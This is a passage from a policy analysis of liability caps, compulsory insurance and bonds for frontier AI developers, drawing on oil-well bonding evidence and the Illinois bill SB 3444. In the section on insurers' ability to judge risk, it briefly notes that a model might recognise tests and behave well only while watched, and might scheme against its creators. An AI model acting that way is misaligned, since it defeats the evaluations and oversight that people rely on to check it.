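|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 75% | 0.32% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

The higher cap makes a catastrophe less likely only if the chance of such a rescue is above 60%. For a cap the size of the nuclear one, the chance would have to be above about 94%, and even then the cap would not help in this example, because the developer spends nothing on prevention at either level. Chances that high seem implausible after a catastrophe. The government did not spare General Motors' shareholders, even though no disaster had turned the public against the company. So a cap would mostly give a rich developer's owners protection that they could not otherwise have counted on.

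With a cap, the pressure for public money would also come from victims rather than the company. If harm reached $1 trillion under a $100 billion cap, victims would be left with $900 billion in losses, and Congress would find it very hard to ignore them. A statute could promise them a fixed sum and no more, but the government could not credibly refuse further help to disaster victims, just as it cannot credibly refuse to save a bank.

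Explicit promises have worked better where the government got something in return. Trout's two examples are the early version of the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government itself covered some of the reactor operators' liability, and the federal program that backs terrorism insurance. In both, a predictable public backstop led private companies to buy or sell more insurance than they otherwise would have. The government did not charge according to risk in either case, and there is evidence that the terrorism program made insurers less careful than similar programs abroad did. Congress phased out the nuclear promise because it worried that reactor operators would also be less careful, and made the operators cover one another instead.

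The experience of the banks that were approved for government money in 2008 but never took it also suggests a danger in capping liability for only a few named developers. Lenders might read the names as a list of companies the government intended to keep alive. Those developers could then borrow more cheaply for all their work, including work that a cap on accident damages was never meant to cover.

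## Can required capital, bonds or insurance restore the incentive?

Required capital, bonds or insurance can largely restore the incentive for a company too poor to pay for the harm it might do. Texas made oil drillers post bonds, and pollution fell as many of the worst operators left the business. The richest AI developers are a harder case, because they already have far more at stake than any insurer would add. Insurance could still put an outside price on their risk, but only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones.

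### Three ways to raise the stakes

A financial responsibility requirement obliges a company to hold enough capital, bonds or insurance to pay for possible harm. A capital requirement makes the owners put in more of their own money, or keeps the company out of the business until they do. A bond is a promise by a third party, called a surety, to pay up to a fixed sum if the company does not. The surety can then reclaim the money from the company, so it charges more to companies it expects to default, or turns them away. An insurer doesn't reclaim what it pays out, so an insured company pays for its risk through the premium.

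Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, and the person has a much stronger reason to ask whether the activity is worth it. The requirement can also encourage care, because a precaution that lowers the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves an uninsured person $100 but takes $500 off the premium if the insurer notices it.

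If insurers cannot observe how careful policyholders are, insurance makes policyholders less careful, because it pays for losses they would otherwise have borne and the premium leaves them with less to lose. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe care, and may be worse when they cannot.

The worked example shows the same thing. The table gives the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe when each company must carry $20 billion of insurance above its own assets:

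| Company's assets | No insurance | Premium tracks care | Premium ignores care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.17% | 0.2% |
| 250 | 0.08% | 0.074% | 0.08% |

The well-priced policy halves the poorest company's expected harm, from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. It reduces expected harm by about $0.3 billion for the company with 100, and by less than $0.1 billion for the richest. A premium that ignores care still discourages the activity by making it more expensive. The poorest company's training program would cost it 0.4 a year instead of 0.2, so it would drop a program worth 0.3.

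That company would never buy the insurance voluntarily. Its safety spending, premium and remaining exposure would total 0.34 a year, compared with 0.2 without insurance, and the policy would cover damages it would avoid paying through bankruptcy anyway.

Whether the company or its insurer pays first also matters. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurer pay only after the company's own assets run out. The order would make no difference in a $1 trillion catastrophe, which would exhaust both the company's assets and the policy. But in a $15 billion accident, a policy that paid first would cover the whole loss, and if the premium were flat, the company would have no financial reason to prevent such accidents.

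Asset requirements keep out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but also some whose activity would do more good than harm. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. That result assumes people can change only the chance of an accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume people can instead change how much harm it does, and find that a complete ban on anyone who could not pay for the harm can be best.

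### Texas oil drillers

The best evidence on these requirements comes from Texas, where thousands of small companies pump oil and gas. An operator is supposed to plug a well once it stops producing, to keep it from polluting groundwater, but a small operator could instead go out of business and leave the job to the state. In 2001 Texas had more than 16,000 such wells, which would cost $4,000 to $5,000 each to plug, according to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001). State law already required financial security, but an operator with a clean record could meet the requirement by paying a $100 annual fee.

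The legislature replaced that arrangement with a bond or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay), set at $25,000 for operators with 10 wells or fewer and $250,000 for those with more than 100. A fifth of operators took in less than about $27,000 a year, so the smaller amount was nearly a year's revenue for many of them. Sureties looked at an operator's finances and safety record before setting a premium, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), so premiums partly reflected how careful the operator was.

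Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, made use of a quirk in the timing. Texas had assigned each operator a month for renewing its annual license, and from March 2002 the bond became compulsory at renewal. For a year, bonded and unbonded operators worked side by side, separated only by the calendar. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives most of the numbers:

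- **Exits.** About 15% of operators left the industry in the year the rule came in, up from 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth the figure was 28%. Among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%.
- **Output.** Production by the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%. There was no clear drop at renewal time in the surrounding years.
- **Abandoned wells.** Departing companies had been leaving the state about 16 unplugged wells a month. Afterward they left about 3.
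- **Pollution.** Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) by about two thirds.

Some of the improvement came from better practice and some from bad operators leaving. Larger companies with cleaner records took over most of the lost production, and Boomhower thinks that part of what disappeared may have cost society more than it was worth. The blowout figure deserves the most caution because Boomhower could not match blowouts to particular companies and instead compared the whole state before and after the law passed in June 2001. Adding Louisiana as a comparison shrinks the fall to 51%, which is still large.

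The Texas rule changed what poor companies did and hardly affected rich ones, as in the table above. But the required amounts were much closer to the cost of the harm in Texas than they could be in AI. A $25,000 bond would have paid to plug five or six wells at the state's cost per well, whereas $20 billion of insurance would cover 2% of the catastrophe in the worked example.

Later work on wells shows how bond requirements can become inadequate. Sarah Armitage, one of Boomhower's coauthors, said in Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* that plugging a well might now cost $50,000 when the operator has posted a bond of only $5,000 to $10,000. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging abandoned wells in 11 of 13 states.

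Companies can also pass on a liability by selling the asset that carries it. In four states, about 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, and wells that have stopped producing are 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years after a sale, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The gap is widest when the buyer is small. Even if small buyers are good at running old wells cheaply, that would not explain why they leave so many unplugged. An AI developer could similarly license a risky model to a thinly funded partner, so a capital, bond or insurance requirement would have to bind both whoever trained the model and whoever runs it.

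### What insurers will sell

Trout's $20 billion ceiling is an estimate of how much cover insurers could provide to one company if they tried, and it is far more than they provide now. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), and policies written expressly for AI provide at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even if perfectly priced, $300 million of insurance would barely change any number in the table.

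Meanwhile, insurers are preparing to stop covering ordinary AI risks. CSIS cites a report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Insurers may choose not to use the exclusions, and most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI rather than to the companies that train it.

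The coverage gap for catastrophes is older and wider. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim to far less than the policy's total. A mandate to carry, say, $20 billion of liability insurance might therefore produce a policy that excludes the very event lawmakers had in mind, so the law would have to name the perils to be covered.

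Insurers are cautious partly because one flaw could cause many claims at once. American property and casualty insurers hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, money set aside for unexpected losses. Trout estimates that this supports $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. Insurers can promise far more than they hold because houses do not all burn down in the same year. Losses from a faulty model that thousands of companies rely on could arrive together, as in a pandemic, and an insurer covering five AI developers would need to hold nearly a dollar for every dollar it promised.

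That makes the cover expensive, since investors want to be paid for tying up money they might lose. If they wanted 10% a year, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year. For the company with $20 billion in assets, the cover would still be worthwhile for society, because it reduces expected harm by $5 billion. For the company with $100 billion, it reduces expected harm by only $0.3 billion, so it would cost several times what it saved.

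### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds are one way to cover losses beyond what insurers' own capital can bear. They have little to do with the bonds that Texas drillers post. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes an AI version, in which the developer would set up a separate legal entity that holds investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would pay for the damage. Insurers already pass on hurricane and earthquake risk this way.

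The difficult part is defining the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would make payment accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, would be faster, but someone has to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. Basing payment on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments over who was to blame, but it weakens each developer's incentive to prevent accidents, because a careless company's accident would also cost its rivals money.

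To reward care, AI Frontiers would tie the coupon to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. The example assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want several times that in return, giving a coupon of 10% to 14%. This high price strengthens the incentive to reduce risk. On $500 million of cover, a developer that halved its risk would save $25 million to $35 million a year if the coupon halved too, compared with $5 million under a policy priced at the expected loss.

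But $500 million is the top of the range that AI Frontiers expects the market to support at first, for five developers combined, rising to perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. A saving of $35 million is tiny for a company such as Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in one quarter. The index is also a worry. AI Frontiers compares it to a credit rating, and the rating agencies, paid by the issuers, gave top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

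So these bonds look too small to change a large developer's behavior much, but they might still provide useful information. If investors refused to buy them at any plausible price, that would suggest the danger is greater than the developers admit.

### Can an insurer see the risk?

The usual objection to AI insurance is that nobody has loss data. CSIS reports that generative AI fails outright on three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable. The possible loss is too large, its frequency is unknown, and insurers know much less than their customers do. As a first step, CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the one for aviation.

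Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that every new risk starts without a loss record. Insurers had almost no loss record for nuclear power in the 1970s, yet they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time gave a figure of 1 in 20,000. Trout adds that testing a live AI system for failures is far cheaper than testing a reactor.

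Insurance rewards care only if careful developers pay lower premiums than careless ones. An insurer that charged every developer double the fair price for its risk would double the reward for care, while one that got the average exactly right but charged every developer the same would not reward care at all. The insurer therefore needs to know which precautions work and whether the developer is taking them, but even developers are unsure what works against the worst risks from AI. Tests may not provide the answer, because a model that recognized a test could behave well until it was over. Trout acknowledges that AI systems scheming against their creators would make the insurer's job harder.

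Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude, according to Trout, that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. They draw on cyber insurance, the closest recent case, which gives their view considerable support. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS finds that it did so without developing the means to check what customers told their insurers. For years, insurers relied on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in about themselves.

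According to Trout, insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from a breach by supplying lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of the failure might prove negligence. This protected the insurer's money but did not make future victims safer. Strict liability would remove the motive, since victims would not have to prove negligence, and this is one of Trout's reasons for preferring it for catastrophes.

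Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication. The insurers also make money, so their prices must be about right overall. Even a crude price based only on a company's size and how widely it sells its product discourages excessive activity.

Both sides can be right. If AI insurance took as long to mature as cyber insurance did, it would arrive too late for the models developers are building now. Insurers can scan a customer's network for known weaknesses, but there is no comparable scan to check whether a model would act against its users.

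### A mutual for the largest developers

Trout accepts much of this and concludes that the design of the mandate matters more than its size. Trout would require only a few major developers to buy cover, and only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, rather than have every AI company buy a modest amount of cover for every kind of harm from the cheapest insurer. The mandate would also forbid pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their own parent. Captives have little independence from the companies they are supposed to check, and Google and Microsoft already use them.

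Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer to write all the cover, as a nonprofit mutual owned by its policyholders. Each developer would pay according to its risk and level of activity. Because the mutual would bear losses from all of them, it would gain from safety research that any one developer would rather leave to its rivals. No member would control the board. If the industry did not set up a mutual, Trout would have the government require the cover and push insurers into a joint pool, where developers would face higher premiums and a less friendly relationship with their insurers. For American nuclear reactors, a joint pool covers some risks and a mutual covers others.

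A mutual insurer might also ease the antitrust problem behind Amodei's request for a waiver. Trout notes that federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, as long as they do not organize a boycott. The members could agree on safety standards as conditions of coverage, but they could not arbitrarily exclude a rival.

Insurance can make a rich developer safer if the developer underestimates its own risk. In the table at the start of the section, $20 billion of cover barely changes what a rich developer does, but that calculation assumes the developer judges its risk correctly. A company with $250 billion at stake that thinks its risk is a tenth of the true level would spend very little on prevention on its own, and the true chance of catastrophe would be 0.8% a year. If an insurer that understood the danger priced $20 billion of cover accurately, the chance would fall to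 0.44%, and expected harm would drop by $3.6 billion a year. The policy would be worth buying even if it cost $2 billion a year.

So for the richest developers, the case for a mandate depends on overconfidence, which Trout thinks is common in the industry, and on an insurer that judges the risk better than they do. A mutual with inspectors inside every leading company might be able to do that. But it would have only a handful of members, and all of them would pay lower premiums if its standards were lax. After a disaster at one member, the others' shares would probably fall too, just when the mutual needed money from them.

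Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, gives a different reason to keep such a scheme narrow. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance, and a company's liability policy often pays for the same injury again. Customers bear the cost through higher prices. Broad strict liability could therefore make AI safer and still leave the public worse off, if the additional insurance cost more than the added safety was worth. This argument is persuasive for everyday injuries but weaker for a power grid collapse, because victims' own policies usually exclude that too.

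If losses exceeded what a mutual could pay, the joint liability described earlier could cover the rest. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests basing each developer's share on its computing power and AI revenue. Trout separately suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers risk-based premiums.

### Why a cap often comes with the mandate

Proposals for compulsory insurance often include a liability cap, as the nuclear scheme does. Trout thinks premiums would be prohibitive without one. Channeling liability to the developer would also help, because insurers would face fewer lawsuits and could commit more money to the industry.

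An insurer can limit its exposure through its policy, so it does not strictly need Congress to cap liability. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance up to some amount, and a driver who does more damage still owes the rest. But in most states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle a claim within the policy limit can end up owing the whole judgment, and a legal cap would limit that judgment. A cap also gives developers a reason to accept the insurance mandate.

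What this costs in safety depends on where the cap sits. The table assumes $20 billion of insurance with premiums that track care:

| Company's assets | Insurance, no cap | Insurance, cap of 120 | Insurance, cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 0.17% | 1% |
| 250 | 0.074% | 0.17% | 1% |

A cap of 120 does not raise the risk at the two poorer companies, since neither could pay more than that even with its insurance. At the richest company, it more than doubles the chance of catastrophe. The worst choice in the table is a cap equal to the insured amount. It ensures that every dollar owed can be paid, but the companies with assets of 100 and 250 would take much less care than they would with no insurance and no cap.

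Trout's 2024 plan avoids that mistake by setting the cap well above what the companies could pay and requiring insurance up to the cap. But the plan no longer works as described if insurers can supply at most $20 billion of cover, as Trout later estimated. A company with $100 billion in assets and a $200 billion cap would need $100 billion of cover, five times that limit. For a developer with $250 billion, a cap above what it could pay would be so high that it would hardly reassure an insurer whose exposure stopped at $20 billion anyway. A legislature could instead require $20 billion of insurance and leave liability above that uncapped, as states do with drivers. Developers would probably fight this because they would get no cap in return.

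## Would a cap favor the largest developers over new entrants?

A liability cap would favor the largest developers, because a company gains from it only if it could otherwise lose more than the cap. But the direct saving would be small next to their revenue, and the conditions and size thresholds that lawmakers attach would probably affect competition more. Uncapped liability can also keep newcomers out, especially when startups must also buy insurance they can't afford.

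### What a cap of $60 billion is worth

In the worked example, a strictly liable developer's yearly cost is its safety spending plus its expected damages. In billions of dollars:

| Company's assets | Yearly cost with no cap | Yearly cost with a cap of 60 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

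The poorest company saves nothing, because bankruptcy already limits its loss to less than the cap. The company with 250 saves nearly three times as much as the one with 100. But a saving of $290 million is unlikely to decide who wins a market, since it is less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If safety work cost ten times as much, the saving would be about $1.8 billion, or nearly 3% of that revenue, and might matter.

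Without a cap, the poorest company has an advantage of $0.51 billion a year over the one with $250 billion. A cap cuts this to $0.22 billion, which levels the field somewhat. But the poorest company has its advantage because it spends nothing on prevention and expects to pay for only 2% of the harm it might do, leaving its potential victims to bear the rest. A cap narrows the gap by letting rich companies take less care. Requiring more care from poor companies would be a better remedy.

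### Conditions and thresholds

A company has to spend money to qualify for a conditional cap, and much of that cost is the same whatever the company's size. Suppose audits, reports and compliance staff cost $50 million a year. The developer with $250 billion in assets would still come out about $235 million ahead. But a developer would need about $77 billion in assets to break even, so smaller ones would not seek the cap. Those developers might still lose business if customers took qualification as a mark of safety.

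According to Quartz (2026), SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would protect developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would apply only to models built with more than $100 million of computing, which would probably cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A company whose cheaper model caused the same harm would get no protection under the bill.

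A cap that covers only models above a cost threshold favors whoever reached the frontier first. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A newcomer might then match last year's $500 million model for $50 million, creating much the same danger without the same legal protection.

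PPC Land reports that a developer could also skip the bill's safety protocol for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one already evaluated. A company updating its tenth model could use this exemption often, but a company releasing its first probably could not.

### Startups

The table understates what a cap is worth to a promising startup. Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets and future profits worth another $100 billion to its owners. It could borrow against those profits to pay damages, so without a cap it could lose $120 billion. A $60 billion cap would halve that maximum loss and save the company about $140 million a year, provided its customers stay after the catastrophe.

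An accident costing $1 billion would ruin most startups long before a $60 billion cap applied. A cap low enough to save them would remove nearly all the deterrent for a rich developer. Lawmakers could scale the cap to each company's size, but they would then have to stop rich companies from moving risky work into small subsidiaries.

Insurance mandates are the clearest way strict rules could shut out startups. If $20 billion of cover cost $2 billion a year, as in the earlier example, a company with $20 billion in assets would spend a tenth of them on the premium each year, while Anthropic would spend only about 3% of its revenue. The Texas bonding rule likewise drove out mainly the smallest oil drillers.

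A higher cap would favor the largest developers if lawmakers required each developer to prove that it could pay the full amount. Suppose insurers would cover at most $20 billion. With a $60 billion cap, a company would need $40 billion of its own. With a $200 billion cap, it would need $180 billion, which would exclude nearly everyone except the present leaders. The lower cap would admit more companies, but each would run a 0.33% yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.1% under the higher cap.

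In the 2024 proposal for a capped and insured industry, Trout accepted that liability would create barriers to entry, but cited scholars who expect AI to become a natural monopoly anyway. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. AI has not yet become one, so the barriers still matter. Trout also argued that compulsory insurance keeps premiums down because the riskiest companies are no longer the main buyers. Trout's later plan would require only a few major developers to carry insurance, which would spare startups the premium but leave them unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

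Many startups build products on a larger company's model, and liability could lead that company to cut them off. Suppose a developer that can lose at most $250 billion earns $100,000 a year from a startup whose product has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer's expected loss is $250,000 a year, so it closes the account, much as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers. With a $60 billion cap, its expected loss falls to $60,000, so it keeps the customer. The cap helps the startup, but the total expected harm is $1 million a year, so society gains only if the product is worth more than that.

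Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the related worry that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for harm its customers' agents cause may prefer to run the agents itself. A cap would weaken this motive, though developers have many other commercial reasons to compete with their customers.

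### When dangerous work moves to small companies

Liability can also increase the number of small companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as toxic substances at work, which may cause disease decades after exposure. A large company that expects ruinous claims has a reason to hand the dangerous task to a small one, which may have closed or run out of money by the time anyone sues.

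To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins linked the tougher liability rules of the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered many hazardous industries. They estimated that companies' efforts to avoid damages had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause, since small companies form for many reasons.

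Other economists later showed that this evidence has another explanation. Greater liability can draw small companies into an industry through ordinary market forces, even if every company can pay its damages. For example, if expected damages rise faster than output, greater liability raises costs per unit more for large companies than for small ones. An increase in small companies therefore doesn't prove that large ones were getting rid of dangerous work.

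*Accidents Waiting to Happen* tests the idea on pollution, using differences between states' hazardous-waste laws and changes in those laws over time. After accounting for the possibility that pollution itself influences which states adopt strict liability, it finds that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe. Small companies may have specialized in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number did not necessarily grow. The 20% figure therefore deserves little weight, but the concern that dangerous work will shift to companies with less to lose remains.

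A frontier developer with $250 billion pays $0.71 billion a year to run a risky program itself, but $0.20 billion if it can move the program to a separate company with only $20 billion. A $60 billion cap cuts the gain from moving by more than half. The cap could therefore make the industry safer if it kept enough programs at rich companies.

A program's yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.08% at the rich company without a cap, 0.33% there with one, and 1% at the small company. Even if the cap stopped every move to the small company, it would lower the average risk only if more than about 28% of programs would otherwise have moved. Frontier training also needs enormous amounts of computing, which a thinly funded company would struggle to rent without its parent's backing. Running agents on a finished model needs much less, so companies are more likely to move deployment than training.

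The study by Ringleb and Wiggins and the evidence on Texas drillers suggest opposite effects because the rules differed. Liability alone lets a company with few assets take on risks whose damages it couldn't pay for, while requiring proof that it can pay keeps that company out.

### Open-weight developers

Some rich developers, including Google and OpenAI, have published the weights of their models. Developers that do this lose control of the model. Ball points out that they often cannot monitor how people use it, and cannot guarantee other safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards, often with very little computing power.

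If users could remove every safeguard from an open-weight model, its developer's spending on safeguards would achieve nothing. With $250 billion at stake, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 billion a year in damages, or $0.6 billion with a $60 billion cap. The cap would save it $1.9 billion a year, more than six times what it would save a similar company that kept its model private. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, and expected damages this large are a plausible reason. An open-weight developer also has no subscribers to spread the cost across.

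So an unconditional cap could help open-weight developers more than anyone, but only by shifting the cost to victims, because the expected harm would be $10 billion a year with or without the cap. The assumption that no precaution works is extreme, since a developer can still remove dangerous material from its training data or decide not to publish.

A conditional cap could instead put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. If it required developers to monitor use or keep safeguards in place, developers of private models could qualify but open-weight developers could not. Whether this would be unfair depends on how dangerous open models are. Ball thought in 2025 that their benefits at the frontier probably outweighed the additional risk, but that this could change. By October 2026 Sam Altman was warning of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, according to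 Kahn. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view because it sells competing private models, but safety advocates without such an interest have raised similar concerns.

American startups that build on foreign open models would be especially exposed to liability. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives two examples, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. If such a product did serious harm, victims would have trouble collecting from the Chinese developer and would probably sue the American company. Under a threshold like the one in Illinois, that company's protection could depend on whether the computing that the Chinese developer had paid for counted toward the threshold.

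### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often by making them too expensive for competitors. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the best-known charge of this kind against an AI company when he attacked the plan that Amodei (2026) had just published in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan calls for risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the labs and limits on the pace of development. His charge did not concern a liability cap, since none of the plan's five principles would limit damages.

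VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks said the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In July he had accused Anthropic of not wanting competition, but that dispute was about labeling Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. According to Eastland, Sacks prefers existing liability law to new rules, so it would be odd to cite him in favor of a cap. Still, his point about fixed costs applies directly to a cap with expensive conditions.

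Treasury Secretary Bessent came closer to accusing the labs of seeking a cap for commercial advantage. Pringle reports that he told CNBC a liability shield would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people." At the September hearing where he refused an exemption, he also said that large labs must not achieve regulatory capture, but Bracken reports that remark alongside his call for more American open-source models, not as part of his argument about liability.

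Commentators on the right and left have made broader versions of the charge when writing about safety rules. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

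The developers reply that their proposals spare smaller companies. Amodei wrote on X that California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that lighter tests for models behind the frontier help challengers. He also argued that AI concentrates power regardless of regulation, because it favors whoever has the most computing power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, and only to their models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

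If Amodei's November plan kept similar thresholds, it would spare nearly all the small custom models that worry Sacks, which is a good answer to his charge. But the same thresholds would make a liability cap less fair to small companies. An exemption from audits saves a startup money, while an exemption from a cap leaves it with full liability when its largest rivals are protected.

The largest developers also disagree about caps. OpenAI said it backed the Illinois bill because such approaches focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. Anthropic opposed it, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would probably have been among those who benefited most from the bill, so its opposition is some evidence that not every leading lab wants protection from liability.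 The evidence is weak, though, because criticizing a bill that a rival supports carries little risk and suits a company that markets itself as careful.

If a cap left fewer competitors, the race might be less dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the cap would also make each remaining developer less careful, and customers would have fewer alternatives if prices rose.

### What happened under other liability limits

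Small aircraft provide some evidence about how limits on liability affect entry. In 1994, Congress ended most suits over old small planes. This mainly helped established makers, because a newcomer has no old planes to be sued over. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, resumed in 1996. Yet Cirrus, a small company that had sold kits for home-built planes, also won approval for its first factory-built model in 1998. The economy was booming at the time, so the law may not have been the cause.

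Online platforms are a closer match for a young industry. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects platforms of any size from most lawsuits over what their users post. Google and Facebook did not exist yet, so the protection did not lock in the companies that led the market then. A few companies later came to dominate, but that could be because platforms become more useful as more people join them. Congress protected every American platform at once, so there is no comparison group to show whether the law contributed.

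Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed in 2021 that platforms should keep their Section 230 protection only if they had systems to find and remove unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, and critics said that smaller rivals would struggle to build them. However, Zuckerberg suggested that the requirement could vary with a platform's size.

Copyright law already has a conditional safe harbor, but one startup that met its conditions could not afford the litigation to prove it. Since 1998, websites have been able to avoid damages for users' uploads if, among other things, they remove infringing material when the owner complains. Universal Music sued the video site Veoh in 2007. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009, went bankrupt a few months later after spending heavily on its defense, and won again on appeal in 2011. YouTube faced a similar suit from Viacom, but it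 belonged to Google and could afford to fight until the two sides settled in 2014.

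## Can a cap tied to safeguards reduce risk?

A cap tied to safeguards can reduce risk if the law demands more care than the developer would take anyway, and if someone checks that the developer complies. But a developer will accept the safeguards only while the cap is worth more to it than they cost, which limits how much safety a legislature can obtain this way. A plain safety requirement doesn't have this limit. Illinois and California both considered shielding AI developers in return for safeguards, but Illinois senators never voted on the proposal, and California's legislature removed the shield before passing its bill.

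### What a legislature can buy

Take the developer with $100 billion in assets from the worked example. With no cap, it spends $320 million a year on prevention and expects to pay another $200 million in damages. The table compares some offers, in billions of dollars:

| Offer | Company's yearly cost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.52 | 0.2% |
| Cap of 60 for spending 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.11% |
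| Cap of 20 for spending 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.37% |
| Full immunity for spending 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.07% |
| No cap, but the law requires 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.11% |
| No cap, but the law requires 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02% |

The developer would accept the cap of 60 because it comes out slightly ahead. The public gains much more, since expected harm falls from $2 billion a year to about $1 billion. The developer would also accept the cap of 20, but that deal makes a catastrophe nearly twice as likely. Its spending requirement is lower than what the developer would have spent without the deal, though having a requirement makes it look like a safety law.

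Even full immunity cannot get this company to spend more than 0.52 on safety, because a shield is worth only the expected liability it removes. A company with assets of 20 expects to pay only 0.2 a year in liability, so it would spend no more than 0.2 on safety in return for immunity.

A legislature could instead require the same spending without offering a cap in return. With a requirement of 0.45, the chance of catastrophe would still be 0.11%, and victims could collect up to $100 billion instead of $60 billion. The company would be about $40 million a year worse off than under the deal, so it would probably lobby against the requirement. The argument for trading a cap for safeguards is therefore mostly political. The trade might also help an agency that doesn't know what to require, because developers would have a reason to prove that their safeguards work.

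### What developers would have to do

The clearest attempt at such a trade is SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed in February 2026 and that OpenAI supported. To qualify for the liability shield, a developer would have to publish a transparency report and a safety protocol, and follow the protocol before releasing the model (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, 2026).

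The developer would write the protocol itself. It would have to summarize its tests, risk thresholds, precautions and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. It would have to state "whether and how" it uses outside testers, so a developer that used none could meet the requirement by saying so. The developer could also redact trade secrets and proprietary information. Because the duty to follow the protocol covers only the period before release, a developer that stopped monitoring its model a month later would apparently keep its protection.

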